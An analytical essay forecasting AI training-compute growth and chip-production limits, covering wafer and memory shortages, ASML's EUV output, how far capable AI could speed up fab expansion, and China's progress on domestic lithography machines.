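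Dean expected packaging and memory to limit chip production through 2027, while wafers remained plentiful. AI chips used at most 3% of the output of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm production lines in 2023, and he calculated that even yearly doubling would keep their share below about 40% in 2027. After that, he expected a wafer shortage to slow growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. Chips would still improve 1.35-fold a year, so the world's production of computing power would grow about 1.7-fold a year.

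### If spending stops rising

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov argues that the slowdown will last much longer. He measures growth in the speed of the computers used for training, so longer runs don't affect his growth rate. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips that together could perform 7.2e18 FLOP/s. The site in Abilene, Texas, planned for 2026, would perform 1.1e21 FLOP/s, a 160-fold increase in four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

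Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending more money. Nesov estimates that the cost of a leading training system grows 2.35-fold a year, while computing power per dollar grows only 1.4-fold. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He considers the first just about possible, and the second possible only if AI has become a transformative commercial success. Once spending stops rising, compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would grow 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years.

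A commenter on the essay calculates the growth of training compute from the supply of chips instead of money. He multiplies computing power per unit of chip area, the area of chips produced, the share of those chips used in one run and the length of the run. Once the share stops rising, he expects production to grow 1.3-fold a year and efficiency 1.2-fold, so training compute would grow about 1.55-fold a year. Nesov gets nearly the same rate if spending keeps rising by 10% a year, as it might when the largest companies grow richer, and agrees that the second 2,000-fold increase might then arrive in 2045 instead of 2050.

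Even if Nvidia's profit margins vanished and the cost of a training system fell by 60%, Nesov calculates that this would save less than three years. Another commenter argues that both growth rates are too high because chip designers pay for research out of their sales. If spending on chips levelled off, research would too, and efficiency might almost stop improving. Nesov replies that computing power per dollar has kept improving for decades and that the specific causes have always been hard to predict. That is a fair reason to expect some further improvement, but the commenter's mechanism is plausible, so growth could fall below 1.4-fold.

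Nesov doesn't especially expect this slowdown. It would happen only if AI earns too little to justify further spending and no technical advance changes that before the 2030s.

### Money and chips in 2026

Funding has not run out yet. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the US think tank CNAS, says that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it for AI. Nesov's $140 billion system would cost about a fifth of that. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the five companies' capital spending was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep increasing it.

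Chips have become scarce at the same time. CNAS reports that electric power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, and that chip production replaced it in 2026, the reverse of the order Epoch expected for 2030. TSMC's 3 nm lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and have run close to or above 100% since late that year, partly because TSMC has delayed maintenance. Customers have booked its 2 nm capacity through 2028 and all the capacity of a planned fourth fab in Arizona on which construction hadn't begun.

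AI companies had previously obtained more wafers by outbidding makers of phones and other products. The commenter who proposed the 1.55-fold rate thought in 2025 that AI used only 5–10% of TSMC's leading-edge output. Even if most of the output was going to other products, AI companies couldn't buy all of it, because TSMC reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices. TSMC also uses the same kinds of wafers to make other chips for AI data centres, including networking chips and ordinary processors. AI's share therefore seems to be limited to well below 100%, and Dean's forecast that wafers wouldn't be a problem before 2028 was too optimistic.

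Memory is at least as scarce. AI now makes up most of the demand for DRAM, the working memory in computers, including the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on AI chips. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025, and the head of SK Hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030. Memory makers once relied on fitting more data onto each wafer, but those improvements have stalled.

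The shortage arose because TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, despite the sudden interest in AI after ChatGPT. They were cautious because customers had ordered more than they needed in earlier booms, and the memory makers were losing money. They are now investing more, but according to CNAS, another fab takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. TSMC's chief executive said in April 2026 that supply wouldn't meet demand until 2027.

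Shortages also weaken Nesov's assumption about prices. CNAS cites market data showing that renting an H100, a chip from 2023, costs more now than it did several years ago. If computing power gets more expensive, $140 billion buys a smaller training system than he calculated. But high prices also give chipmakers a reason to build fabs, so demand for AI may raise the industry's growth rate before AI does any engineering.

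Developers also chose to pause some training in 2026 for safety reasons. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI describes pausing part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models until it had additional safeguards. At fivefold annual growth, a two-week delay makes the largest run at any given time only 6% smaller, while a six-month delay would make it less than half the size. Chips continue to arrive during a pause, so a developer could make up some of the loss by using more of them afterwards.

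### The world's compute and a single run

*Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, 2025) examines how far chip manufacturing could expand over a decade. It considers a large expansion plausible, but concludes that a shortage of skilled people makes it unlikely that manufacturing growth alone would bring the world's cumulative compute capacity above 1e36 FLOP by 2034.

This is a limit on what all the world's AI chips could calculate over many years, so it can't be compared directly with a training run. At the end of 2025, the world had about 20 million H100 equivalents, which could perform about 2.5e29 operations in a year at the Llama run's speed per chip. Astra's training used 0.4% of that amount. If the largest run of the early 2030s used 1% of everything the world's chips had ever calculated, a total of 1e36 would allow a run of 1e34.

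The limit is also very loose. If the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, its cumulative output would reach only about 1e33 FLOP by the end of 2034, a thousandth of Negele and colleagues' limit. Their result rules out the highest requirements, such as the 1e38 FLOP of Cotra's long-horizon anchor, unless algorithms improve enough to reduce them. It is little help in judging whether developers can reach 1e31 FLOP. AI might also loosen the limit, since an AI engineer would provide skilled work.

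### Years needed to close the gap

The table applies the formula for closing a compute gap to four growth rates. The last column assumes that the current pace continues for two more years and then slows to the commenter's rate.

| Compute gap | 5 times a year | 3.55 times | 1.55 times | 1.4 times | 3.55 times for two years, then 1.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 years | 3.6 | 10.5 | 13.7 | 6.7 |
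| 2,000 | 4.7 years | 6.0 | 17.3 | 22.6 | 13.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.6 years | 10.9 | 31.5 | 41.1 | 27.7 |

If Astra is the starting point, these gaps correspond to requirements of 1e29, 2e30 and 1e33 FLOP. Whether compute grows 5-fold or 3.55-fold a year matters much less than whether growth slows sharply. Compared with 5-fold growth, closing a gap of 2,000 takes just over a year longer at 3.55-fold and almost 18 years longer at 1.4-fold.

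Better algorithms would shorten all of these times, especially when compute grows slowly. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a 2,000-fold gap would close in 5.3 years even if compute grew 1.4-fold a year. But if algorithmic progress slows in proportion to the growth of compute, as Whitfill and colleagues' model implies, closing the gap would take 13.4 years.

### Why ordinary fabs have to come first

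The first AI capable enough to speed up chip production has to be trained on chips from fabs that AI hasn't yet sped up, so faster chip production can't help developers train it.

SEMI expects advanced wafer capacity to grow 14% a year, and computing power per unit of chip area has improved about 1.35-fold a year. Multiplying these gives an estimate of the industry's ordinary pace: 1.54-fold growth a year, almost exactly the commenter's rate. If chips improve only 1.2-fold a year, the estimate is 1.37-fold, close to Nesov's rate.

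Developers can go faster for a while by using up the one-time gains. A rough estimate of what remains is:

- AI's share of leading-edge wafers rises from 5–10% to half, which gives 5 to 10 times as many AI chips.
- The leading company doubles its share of the world's AI compute.
- It spends 40% of its chips on a single run for nine months. With OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, that would be about 6 times Astra's training compute.

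Multiplied together, these gains would allow a training run 60 to 120 times as large as Astra's. Four years of ordinary growth, to the end of 2030, would multiply that by about 6, to roughly 4e29 to 8e29 FLOP. This is two to four times the 2e29 FLOP that Epoch considered feasible. A higher figure is expected because this estimate assumes that developers use every remaining gain in full and that data centres and power keep up.

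From there, the largest run would grow only 1.54-fold a year and would reach 1e31 FLOP between about 2036 and 2038. If AI had already doubled wafer growth to 28% a year by 2031, the largest run would reach that level only a year or two sooner, because most of the ordinary growth comes from better chip designs.

So the timing depends heavily on where in the range the true requirement lies. If 1e29 FLOP is enough, developers could train an AI chip engineer by about 2030 with chips from ordinary fabs, just as the one-time gains run out. If it takes 1e31 FLOP, they would first face at least five years of slow growth, unless better algorithms or help from less capable AI made up for the missing compute.

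## How much capable AI would speed up chip production

The Samsung engineer estimates that if developers had already trained AI that could do all digital office work at ten times human speed, advanced chip capacity would grow by 16.8% to 18.2% a year over the next two or three years, instead of 14%. If this faster growth lasted ten years, capacity would grow 4.7- to 5.3-fold instead of 3.7-fold, putting the industry two to three years ahead of where it would otherwise be.

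The estimate already allows for capable humanoid robots. He is 70–80% confident in his analysis of the bottlenecks, which is more useful than his growth figure because that figure is a guess he doesn't calculate from the bottlenecks.

### Steps that AI can't hurry

The engineer assumes that AI would finish engineering work 100 to 1,000 times faster and would also plan new fabs and train technicians, leaving only physical work.

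| Step | Usual time | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Getting an EUV machine after ordering it | 12–18 months | Planning and coordination with suppliers |
| Processing one advanced wafer | 14–20 weeks | Waiting between machines |
| Raising yield on a leading-edge process | 1–2 years | The number of wafer runs |
| Building a fab | 2–4 years | Design and scheduling |
| Testing new equipment for faults that develop over time | Weeks to months | Analysis of the results |

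Raising yield probably offers the most room for improvement. If a run takes 17 weeks, only three to six consecutive runs fit into one to two years. An AI that learned as much from two runs would finish in eight months. A fab can also process many variants side by side, so choosing better variants would save time even if each wafer took as long as before. But the AI still couldn't finish before the first run produced wafers.

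Equipment tests are harder to shorten, because some faults appear only after a machine has run for weeks. An AI might learn to predict these faults from early signs, but it would need records of machines that ran until they failed. On a building site, crews can't install equipment until the structure is complete, and bad weather stops work even when the plan is good.

The engineer expects robots to raise a fab's output by less than 1%, by reducing scrap and improving yield. A robot could cause enormous losses by installing the wrong one of two similar seals, so fabs would test robots for months before trusting them. He expects a shortage of technicians, and cites an estimate of a shortfall of 90,000 workers. But entry-level courses take only 8 to 10 weeks, and he thinks AI could help expand them.

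### ASML's output

The engineer gives two figures for ASML's output, 65 EUV machines a year and 65 a quarter, and the yearly one is right. *Financial performance*, part of ASML's 2025 annual report, lists sales of 48 EUV machines in 2025 and 44 in 2024. ASML (2026) puts its 2026 capacity at around 65 standard ("low-NA") EUV machines. *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives third-quarter sales of 17 EUV machines, which fits the yearly figure.

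ASML plans to add 30% to that capacity in 2027. It may add another 30% in 2028, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Capacity would then be about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

This is much faster than the 18.2% the engineer expects with AGI, but it is growth in machine deliveries, while his figure is growth in fab capacity. Fabs keep their old machines, so each year's deliveries add to a stock. Suppose EUV machines are what limits fab capacity, and this year's deliveries add 14% to the stock. If deliveries then grow 30% a year for two years, the stock grows 16% in the first year and 18% in the second. Strong demand alone could therefore produce about the growth rate he expects with AGI. He could reply that AGI would raise growth further, but the baseline would then be higher than 14%.

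By the same calculation, meeting the 28% threshold would require deliveries to rise 2.3-fold in the first year, from 65 machines to about 150, and then by 28% a year, to about 190 in the second year. The engineer's test for changing his mind, more than 200 machines a year within two years, is about as demanding.

Upgrading existing EUV machines to process more wafers could reduce the number of new machines needed. ASML carried out many such upgrades at customers' fabs in 2025. Upgrades are an attractive target for AI engineers because they need no new buildings, though each works only once per machine. ASML already uses AI to shorten product development, choose the order of production steps and diagnose faults in customers' machines, but it doesn't say how much time this saves.

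### The industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to speed up physical production far more. Their note covers industry in general. They call it rough and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

Their guess that AI-directed human labour would raise output tenfold multiplies three smaller gains:

- Workers become about twice as productive. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
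- Firms become about three times as productive, because the best firms outperform the average by roughly that much.
- The number of manual workers doubles as people whose office jobs AI has taken over switch to physical work.

Little of this seems to apply to a leading-edge fab. TSMC and ASML are among the best-run firms in their industries, so the gap between average and top firms doesn't show how much they could improve. TSMC's 3 nm lines are full, and more workers wouldn't make a lithography machine print faster. The gains could be larger on building sites and at smaller suppliers. If one of those suppliers delays ASML, even an ordinary improvement there could matter a lot.

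Robots that build factories and more robots come after AI-directed labour. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long the number of these robots would take to double for the first time.

Their preferred method compares what factories produce with what the factories cost. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note prints billions, evidently by mistake.) If all that output were new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. They think AI management could cut this by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. The calculation leaves out the cost of labour, but they think running factories day and night would roughly make up for it.

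The other method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock, and twice as well as the average person, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. It costs about $100,000, so it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots would also require new factories, and building them quickly is expensive, which raises the estimate to one or two years. If AI also did the office work involved in making robots, the estimate might fall to about a year. Even so, the note's final estimate for the first doublings is "a few years".

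Production then accelerates as robots become cheaper to make. In many industries, costs halve each time production goes through a certain number of doublings, and the paper estimates that the growth rate of robots will double after one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the first doubling takes one year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, there would be 8 times as many robots after three years and 64 times as many after four and a half. If the first doubling takes two years and the growth rate doubles after every five, it would take ten years to get 32 times as many.

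Averages are a poor guide to chipmaking because a dollar of output from an average factory can't replace a dollar's worth of a machine that only one company can make. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML expects demand to exceed its capacity in 2027 and 2028, and that some customers already want to order for 2030. Chipmakers have the money, but ASML can't build machines quickly enough. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that a type of equipment whose costs fall more slowly could hold back growth. EUV optics are a likely example.

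### How fast robots could arrive

Chipmakers would also have to obtain the robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production has been doubling every six months, but from a very small base, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Output of robotic arms, which factories already use, is about 570,000 a year and doubles only every eight years.

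Suppose robots become able to do most manual work, and demand for them jumps hugely at the end of 2027. Denain and Rivière think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. The main shortage would be of reducers, gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Today's output of reducers is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. These estimates assume that people manage the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots, so production could grow faster with very capable AI.

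Even 1.5 million robots would be more than 16 times the shortage of technicians that the Samsung engineer cites. The number of robots is unlikely to be the main obstacle in fabs by 2030, provided chipmakers can outbid other buyers. Whether robots can service a $400 million machine without damaging it is much less certain.

Denain and Rivière also looked at how quickly manufacturers of complex goods have responded to sudden demand. The last column shows the growth factor after each shock divided by the growth factor before the shock.

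| Case | Yearly growth factor before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 times |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 times |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 times |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 times |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 times |

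The estimated range for the most comparable cases is 1.4 to 2.2. If chipmaking responded as strongly, growth in advanced capacity would rise from 14% to at least 60% a year. But in the Second World War governments took over whole industries and converted car factories to make weapons, and nobody can convert a car factory into an advanced fab. The synthetic rubber industry, which started from almost nothing, took four years to build even with wartime funding.

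Chipmaking is already going through a demand shock, but its response has been weaker than that of wartime aircraft production. ASML sold 5% more low-NA machines in 2025 than in 2024, and it plans to expand capacity by 30% in 2027. That is a change of about 1.2 times, similar to the change in drone production. One year is a poor baseline, but the comparison suggests that money alone won't make chipmaking grow as fast as aircraft production did.

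### How much of the work is thinking

Amdahl's law, which gives a project's overall speedup when only one part gets faster, can be used to compare the two sides. Here that part is thinking, meaning design, analysis, planning and anything else a person could do at a computer. If thinking takes 40% of a lead time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project goes 1.56 times as fast. At 90%, it goes 5.3 times as fast.

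If the whole industry expands by the same process but faster, several ordinary years of growth happen in one, so 14% annual growth becomes annual growth by a factor of 1.14 raised to the power of the speed-up.

| Share of lead time spent thinking | Speed-up with thinking 10 times faster | Yearly growth | Speed-up if thinking took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times | 17% | 1.25 times |
| 40% | 1.6 times | 23% | 1.7 times |
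| 52% | 1.9 times | 28% | 2.1 times |
| 70% | 2.7 times | 42% | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 99% | 10 times |

The Samsung engineer's growth rates are consistent with thinking making up 17–24% of the work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling every year for the first robots, which would fit a share of 90%, although their growth comes from adding robot labour rather than speeding up thought. For growth to pass the 28% threshold, the share would have to be about 52%. If the share were 40%, even instant thinking would raise growth only to 24%.

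No one has measured the share of time spent on thinking across the whole industry, and it clearly varies with the task. In a process experiment with three days of engineering and three months in the fab, thinking takes up about 3% of the time. For an EUV machine, final assembly takes four to five of the 12 to 18 months between order and delivery. Suppliers' work and waiting for a production slot probably fill most of the rest. Developing a new kind of machine involves far more design and analysis, so the share should be much higher. AI would therefore help more with developing new kinds of machines than with building more of today's.

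McKinsey's figures for AI in fabs also suggest a small effect, with time savings of at most 20%. But those figures are for much weaker AI than assumed here, so they are closer to a minimum than a forecast.

Dividing lead times into thinking and physical work leaves out waiting. Denain and Rivière find that a new factory can take as little as six to nine months to build in China but usually takes two years or more in the West. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Concrete takes just as long to harden in both places, so most of the difference must come from permits, organisation, the number of workers and willingness to pay. Car plants are simpler than fabs, but fab projects have these kinds of delays too.

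AI could remove some of this waiting, for instance by preparing permit applications or spotting parts that are about to run late. If 40% of a lead time were thinking and another 30% were waiting that AI could eliminate, the project would go 2.9 times faster, and yearly growth would reach 47%. That is probably too optimistic, since regulators and customers would still make many decisions at their own pace.

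A share of 20–40% seems reasonable for expanding existing technology, though this is only a judgement. It implies growth of 17–23% a year for the first few years, which is a real improvement but below the threshold.

### Redesigning the slow steps

Amdahl's law treats the slow steps as fixed, but AI could replace them. The Samsung engineer names several discoveries that would change his mind:

- simulations that predict yield without wafer runs
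- concrete that reaches full strength in hours
- a way to print chips without EUV that manufacturers could expand quickly

His estimate therefore assumes that AI won't soon find ways around the slow steps. This is its most questionable assumption, because inventing such workarounds is one of the main things that millions of AI engineers would do.

He doubts simulation could replace wafer runs, because physicists can't fully simulate even waves on a beach. But an imperfect model that correctly ruled out half the planned experiments would still save months, even if it couldn't explain the defects. It would have to learn from the fab's own data, so it would be least reliable for a new process, which has the fewest records.

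Machines could also become easier to build. Davidson and Hadshar note that most equipment is designed for human operators, and expect large gains once engineers drop that requirement. Lithography machines, for example, might be designed to tolerate less precise parts and correct for them with software. ASML already relies heavily on software for accuracy, since a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can matter.

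Every redesign also has to go through some of the slow steps it is meant to replace. Engineers have to build prototypes, run them long enough to find the faults, and persuade fabs to risk production on them. If half of a 17-year project like ASML's development of EUV were thinking, and AI made that part ten times faster, the project would take about nine years. If 90% were thinking, it would take just over three. A radical alternative to EUV is unlikely to raise chip output in the first few years after capable AI arrives, but it could matter a great deal in the 2030s. China has an extra reason to look for one because it can't buy EUV machines.

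### How long each round takes

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) defines a feedback loop's generation time as the time it takes to complete one cycle. He studies AI that improves AI, but the idea also applies well to chip production. Testing a better scaffold, the software around a model, can take seconds. Improving the first stage of a model's training takes months, and developing a successor to EUV lithography takes decades.

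Ord models capability A as rising in steps, with each step depending on the level before it:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

Here n is the number of completed rounds and f is the gain from one round. If round n takes T(n) years, A can grow without limit by a finite date only if the rounds shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. For example, if the first doubling of computer speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... = 4 years. But if every round takes at least, say, a year, at most four fit into four years, and growth stays finite however large each gain is.

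If each round of growth takes some minimum time, growth can accelerate only so much. Ord finds it plausible that each round would then bring a fixed percentage gain, so growth would settle at a faster but steady rate before levelling off. This undermines the later stages of Davidson and Hadshar's scenario as it applies to chips. They expect the number of robots eventually to double in days or weeks, but if a fab or an EUV machine still takes a year to build, chip output can't respond that quickly.

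Generation time differs from doubling time. A loop that takes two years and doubles output has the same doubling time as one that takes four years and quadruples it. In the shorter loop, though, engineers can use what they learned from the first round to improve the second.

One round of the chip production loop through new fabs includes designing and building the fab, installing its machines, processing wafers, and training a better AI on the new chips. Completing a round in four years would be fast. If a round of software improvement takes three months, AI developers could complete 16 in that time. If every round in either loop brought a 20% gain, the software loop would produce an 18-fold improvement and the chip production loop a 1.2-fold improvement.

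The first round would also improve AI only slightly. If the largest training run grew by 42%, the gain in output from three years at the 28% threshold, Whitfill and colleagues' exponent implies that AI's time horizon would be only 17% longer. The extra chips would help much more with running AI, since developers could run 42% more copies.

Some improvements to chip production, such as process adjustments, machine upgrades and new chip designs, have much shorter rounds. These gains would come first, but each has its own limit. Production would probably improve quickly at first, then more slowly until the first fabs planned by AI open.

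### Estimating the difficulty of a technology

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become but have rarely considered how difficult particular technologies are to develop. Someone who expects molecular machines or swarms of solar collectors around the Sun soon after AI research is automated assumes that the main obstacle is a shortage of brilliant workers. Epoch thinks AI research might well speed up dramatically, but doubts that this is enough to predict when any given technology will arrive.

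Epoch proposes choosing a technology, defining it precisely, stating what the AI can do and how many copies of it exist, and then estimating the time or resources needed. The only public example Epoch could find is by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robots and found that the system could double in weeks. He chose a design that robots could copy quickly, and Amdahl's law doesn't account for this kind of redesign.

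One reasonable objection to this approach is that detailed forecasts of future technology may be unreliable. Epoch replies that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did, but admits that it picked successful examples. It is also reasonable to object that people can't predict what a much smarter AI would invent. Epoch proposes calculating what a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could achieve. If they could build the technology in a few years, smarter ones could too, and if they couldn't, the calculation would at least show which abilities matter.

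Epoch AI also considers growth rates in nature weak evidence about technology. Davidson and Hadshar base their upper limit of days or weeks partly on how fast fruit flies and rats multiply. Flies show that complex things can copy themselves quickly, but their reproduction doesn't depend on mirrors polished to a fraction of a nanometre, as advanced chip production does.

This method suits chip manufacturing better than most subjects, because the technology already exists and people can time each step. The Samsung engineer defines his AI and lists the obstacles but guesses the result. A better estimate might be of how long a million AI engineers would take to raise ASML's output from 65 to 200 machines a year. That would require the lead time of every important part, the number of firms that can make the part, and the time each firm would need to double its output. ASML and its suppliers presumably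 know most of these numbers but don't publish them.

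## Building an alternative supply chain with the help of AI

ASML can already build EUV machines and needs to build more of them. China knows broadly how the machines work, but lacks the suppliers and skills to make one that a chip factory would want to use. The main question is how many years AI could save China in developing such a machine.

### Copying a known technology

ASML depends on 5,100 suppliers, and each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (AI Futures Project and The Substrate, June 2026). Chinese engineers can skip some of the work ASML had to do. For example, ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its EUV light source before switching to tin droplets, but Chinese engineers can start with tin.

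*China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, distinguishes explicit knowledge from tacit know-how. Engineers can get explicit knowledge by taking a machine apart or stealing documents, but tacit know-how moves with the people who have it. In a 2021 CSET survey, seven industry experts rated skilled people about as important to China's toolmakers as the combined importance of investment, blueprints and machines to inspect. People in China's EUV project told Reuters that their prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees.

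China also lacks experience with mass production. TrendForce's *ASML EUV Dominance & China's Semiconductor Equipment Push* (2025) argues that the real barrier is ASML's global supply chain and its three decades of data from busy fabs. A toolmaker can get this data only from a customer willing to run an imperfect machine, and for years Chinese fabs preferred to buy from ASML. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a domestic lithography machine in its fab.

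An AI that has read every paper and patent on EUV would help most with the explicit knowledge, which is also the easiest part for China to get without AI. For the rest, it would need records from Chinese fabs and machines, and some of those don't exist yet.

### China's chipmaking tools in late 2026

| Equipment | State of the Chinese effort | In commercial production? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching, deposition, polishing and cleaning | Chinese firms are gaining market share | Yes |
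| Older "dry" lithography | The toolmaker SMEE says top Chinese chipmakers use its machines | Yes, according to SMEE |
| Immersion DUV for 28 nm chips | A state-owned company plans about 5 machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 | No, fabs are testing them |
| EUV | A prototype produces light but no chips | No |

Immersion DUV machines put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. They can print 28 nm chips in a single exposure, and 7 nm chips if the fab exposes the same layer several times (multipatterning). The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report, names Shanghai Aishengna as the maker of the Chinese machine. The company has absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a toolmaker with ties to Huawei. The report's source expected the machine to need more testing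 and said it was far from matching ASML's.

It is unclear how many Chinese DUV machines have reached fabs. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that Aishengna has delivered the first five. A day earlier, Reuters had said only that chipmakers would receive them during 2026, and Herald Business' *China begins producing DUV lithography machines, sending semiconductor equipment stocks tumbling* reports that late components are delaying this year's production. ASML shipped 131 immersion DUV machines in 2025. Even 20 Chinese machines in 2027 would be only 15% of that, and they would probably be slower and less reliable.

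The machines also use foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the Yuliangsheng machine being tested by SMIC, China's largest foundry, uses projection lenses from Zeiss, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If Aishengna's machines use the same lenses, its output depends on how many it can obtain, and a better AI engineer wouldn't change that until a Chinese firm could make them.

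The EUV effort is further behind. Jacobs reports in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* that a team in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025, built partly from components salvaged from old ASML, Nikon and Canon machines. The government wants it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Neither date refers to commercial production. In September 2026, Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV machines, but he gave no timetable (Lianhe Zaobao, *华为余承东：中国正研发极紫外光刻设备*).

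Other equipment has advanced much faster. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* puts the domestic share of China's chipmaking equipment at 8% in 2021 and 23.2% in 2025, and projects 39% by 2030. CSET finds that China's share of the dry etching tool market rose by eight percentage points between 2019 and 2024. For older lithography, Global Times' *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* reports SMEE's claim that its machines have helped produce more than 10 million wafers. This conflicts with AI Futures Project's finding that chipmakers use SMEE's machines mostly for packaging. Global Times is a state newspaper and the figure is SMEE's own, so it needs independent confirmation. That will be hard to get because China's semiconductor association told its members in 2024 to be careful when talking to foreigners, according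 to American Affairs.

For now, SMIC makes Huawei's AI processors on imported DUV machines. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that Chinese fabs have at least 340 of these machines, and says that only about 40% of the advanced chips made this way work, compared with the usual 80%. Raising the yield to 80% would double China's output of these chips without new lithography machines. SMIC owns the data an AI would need to improve the yield and could start as soon as it had a capable model. The yield might not reach 80%, since every extra exposure in multipatterning is another chance for error.

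China could also use better chip design to compensate for the EUV machines it lacks. Lianhe Zaobao describes Huawei's LogicFolding, which stacks layers of logic circuits vertically to shorten the paths between them. Huawei says that by 2031 its chips could match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process, though it would still be using older manufacturing technology. Since AI is already useful in chip design, this approach could bring gains long before China has an EUV machine.

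### Other ways to make EUV light

ASML's light source fires a laser at droplets of tin, which turn into plasma and emit EUV light. The Chinese company Landau Flint, which grew out of research at Tsinghua University, showed a prototype source of this type at a trade fair in Shanghai. *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026) reports that staff at the fair expected series production to take another three to five years. One of the company's models produces over 15 watts and can run for just over four days. Commercial machines need hundreds of watts and must run reliably for long periods.

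A second approach makes the plasma with an electrical discharge, which its supporters say is simpler, smaller and more energy-efficient. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider®*, asks whether these claims will turn out to be new ideas that still rely on Western technology.

Particle accelerators could replace the plasma as the light source. A Tsinghua project packs electrons into tiny bunches that emit light together, and has reportedly received funding for a test site. The American company xLight wants to use an accelerator to supply light to ASML's machines. AI Futures Project thinks such methods could materially shorten China's path if they succeed, but advises heavy scepticism because the projects are at an early stage.

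AI could help design the light source, because simulations let engineers compare many designs before building one. Landau Flint already develops plasma-modelling software. But the light source is only one of the lithography machine's main parts. Even with a perfect source, the machine would need mirrors as accurate as Zeiss's, and China's leading optics institute is still well behind Zeiss.

### The AI Futures Project forecast

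AI Futures Project uses ASML's history to forecast when China will reach large-scale commercial production with domestic machines, for both immersion DUV at 7 nm and EUV at 5 nm.

Its industry-level method adds the time the world's chip industry took to get from first development to commercial production to the date China started. The product-level method matches China's best machine to an old ASML machine and adds the time ASML needed from that machine onward.

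| Milestone and method | Time the original took | Chinese starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, industry, early | 30 years, from the first research tool (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 2002, when SMEE was founded | 2032 |
| DUV, industry, late | 27 years, from ASML's first DUV machine (1991) to 2018 | 2011, SMEE's first comparable machine | 2038 |
| DUV, product, early | 8 years, from ASML's 2007 machines to one capable of 7 nm (2015) | 2025 prototype | 2033 |
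| DUV, product, late | 11 years, from 2007 to TSMC's 7 nm production | 2025 prototype | 2036 |
| EUV, industry, early | 23 years, from a research consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 2015, the Made in China 2025 plan | 2038 |
| EUV, industry, late | 23 years, as above | 2021, when Huawei took a central role | 2044 |
| EUV, product, early | 12 years, from a 2008 demonstration machine to 2020 | 2025 prototype | 2037 |
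| EUV, product, late | 14 years, from a 2006 demonstration machine to 2020 | 2025 prototype | 2039 |

The midpoints are about 2035 for DUV and 2038 or 2041 for EUV. The ranges show how much the result depends on the choice of dates, so they aren't confidence intervals. All of these estimates rely on a single company's history.

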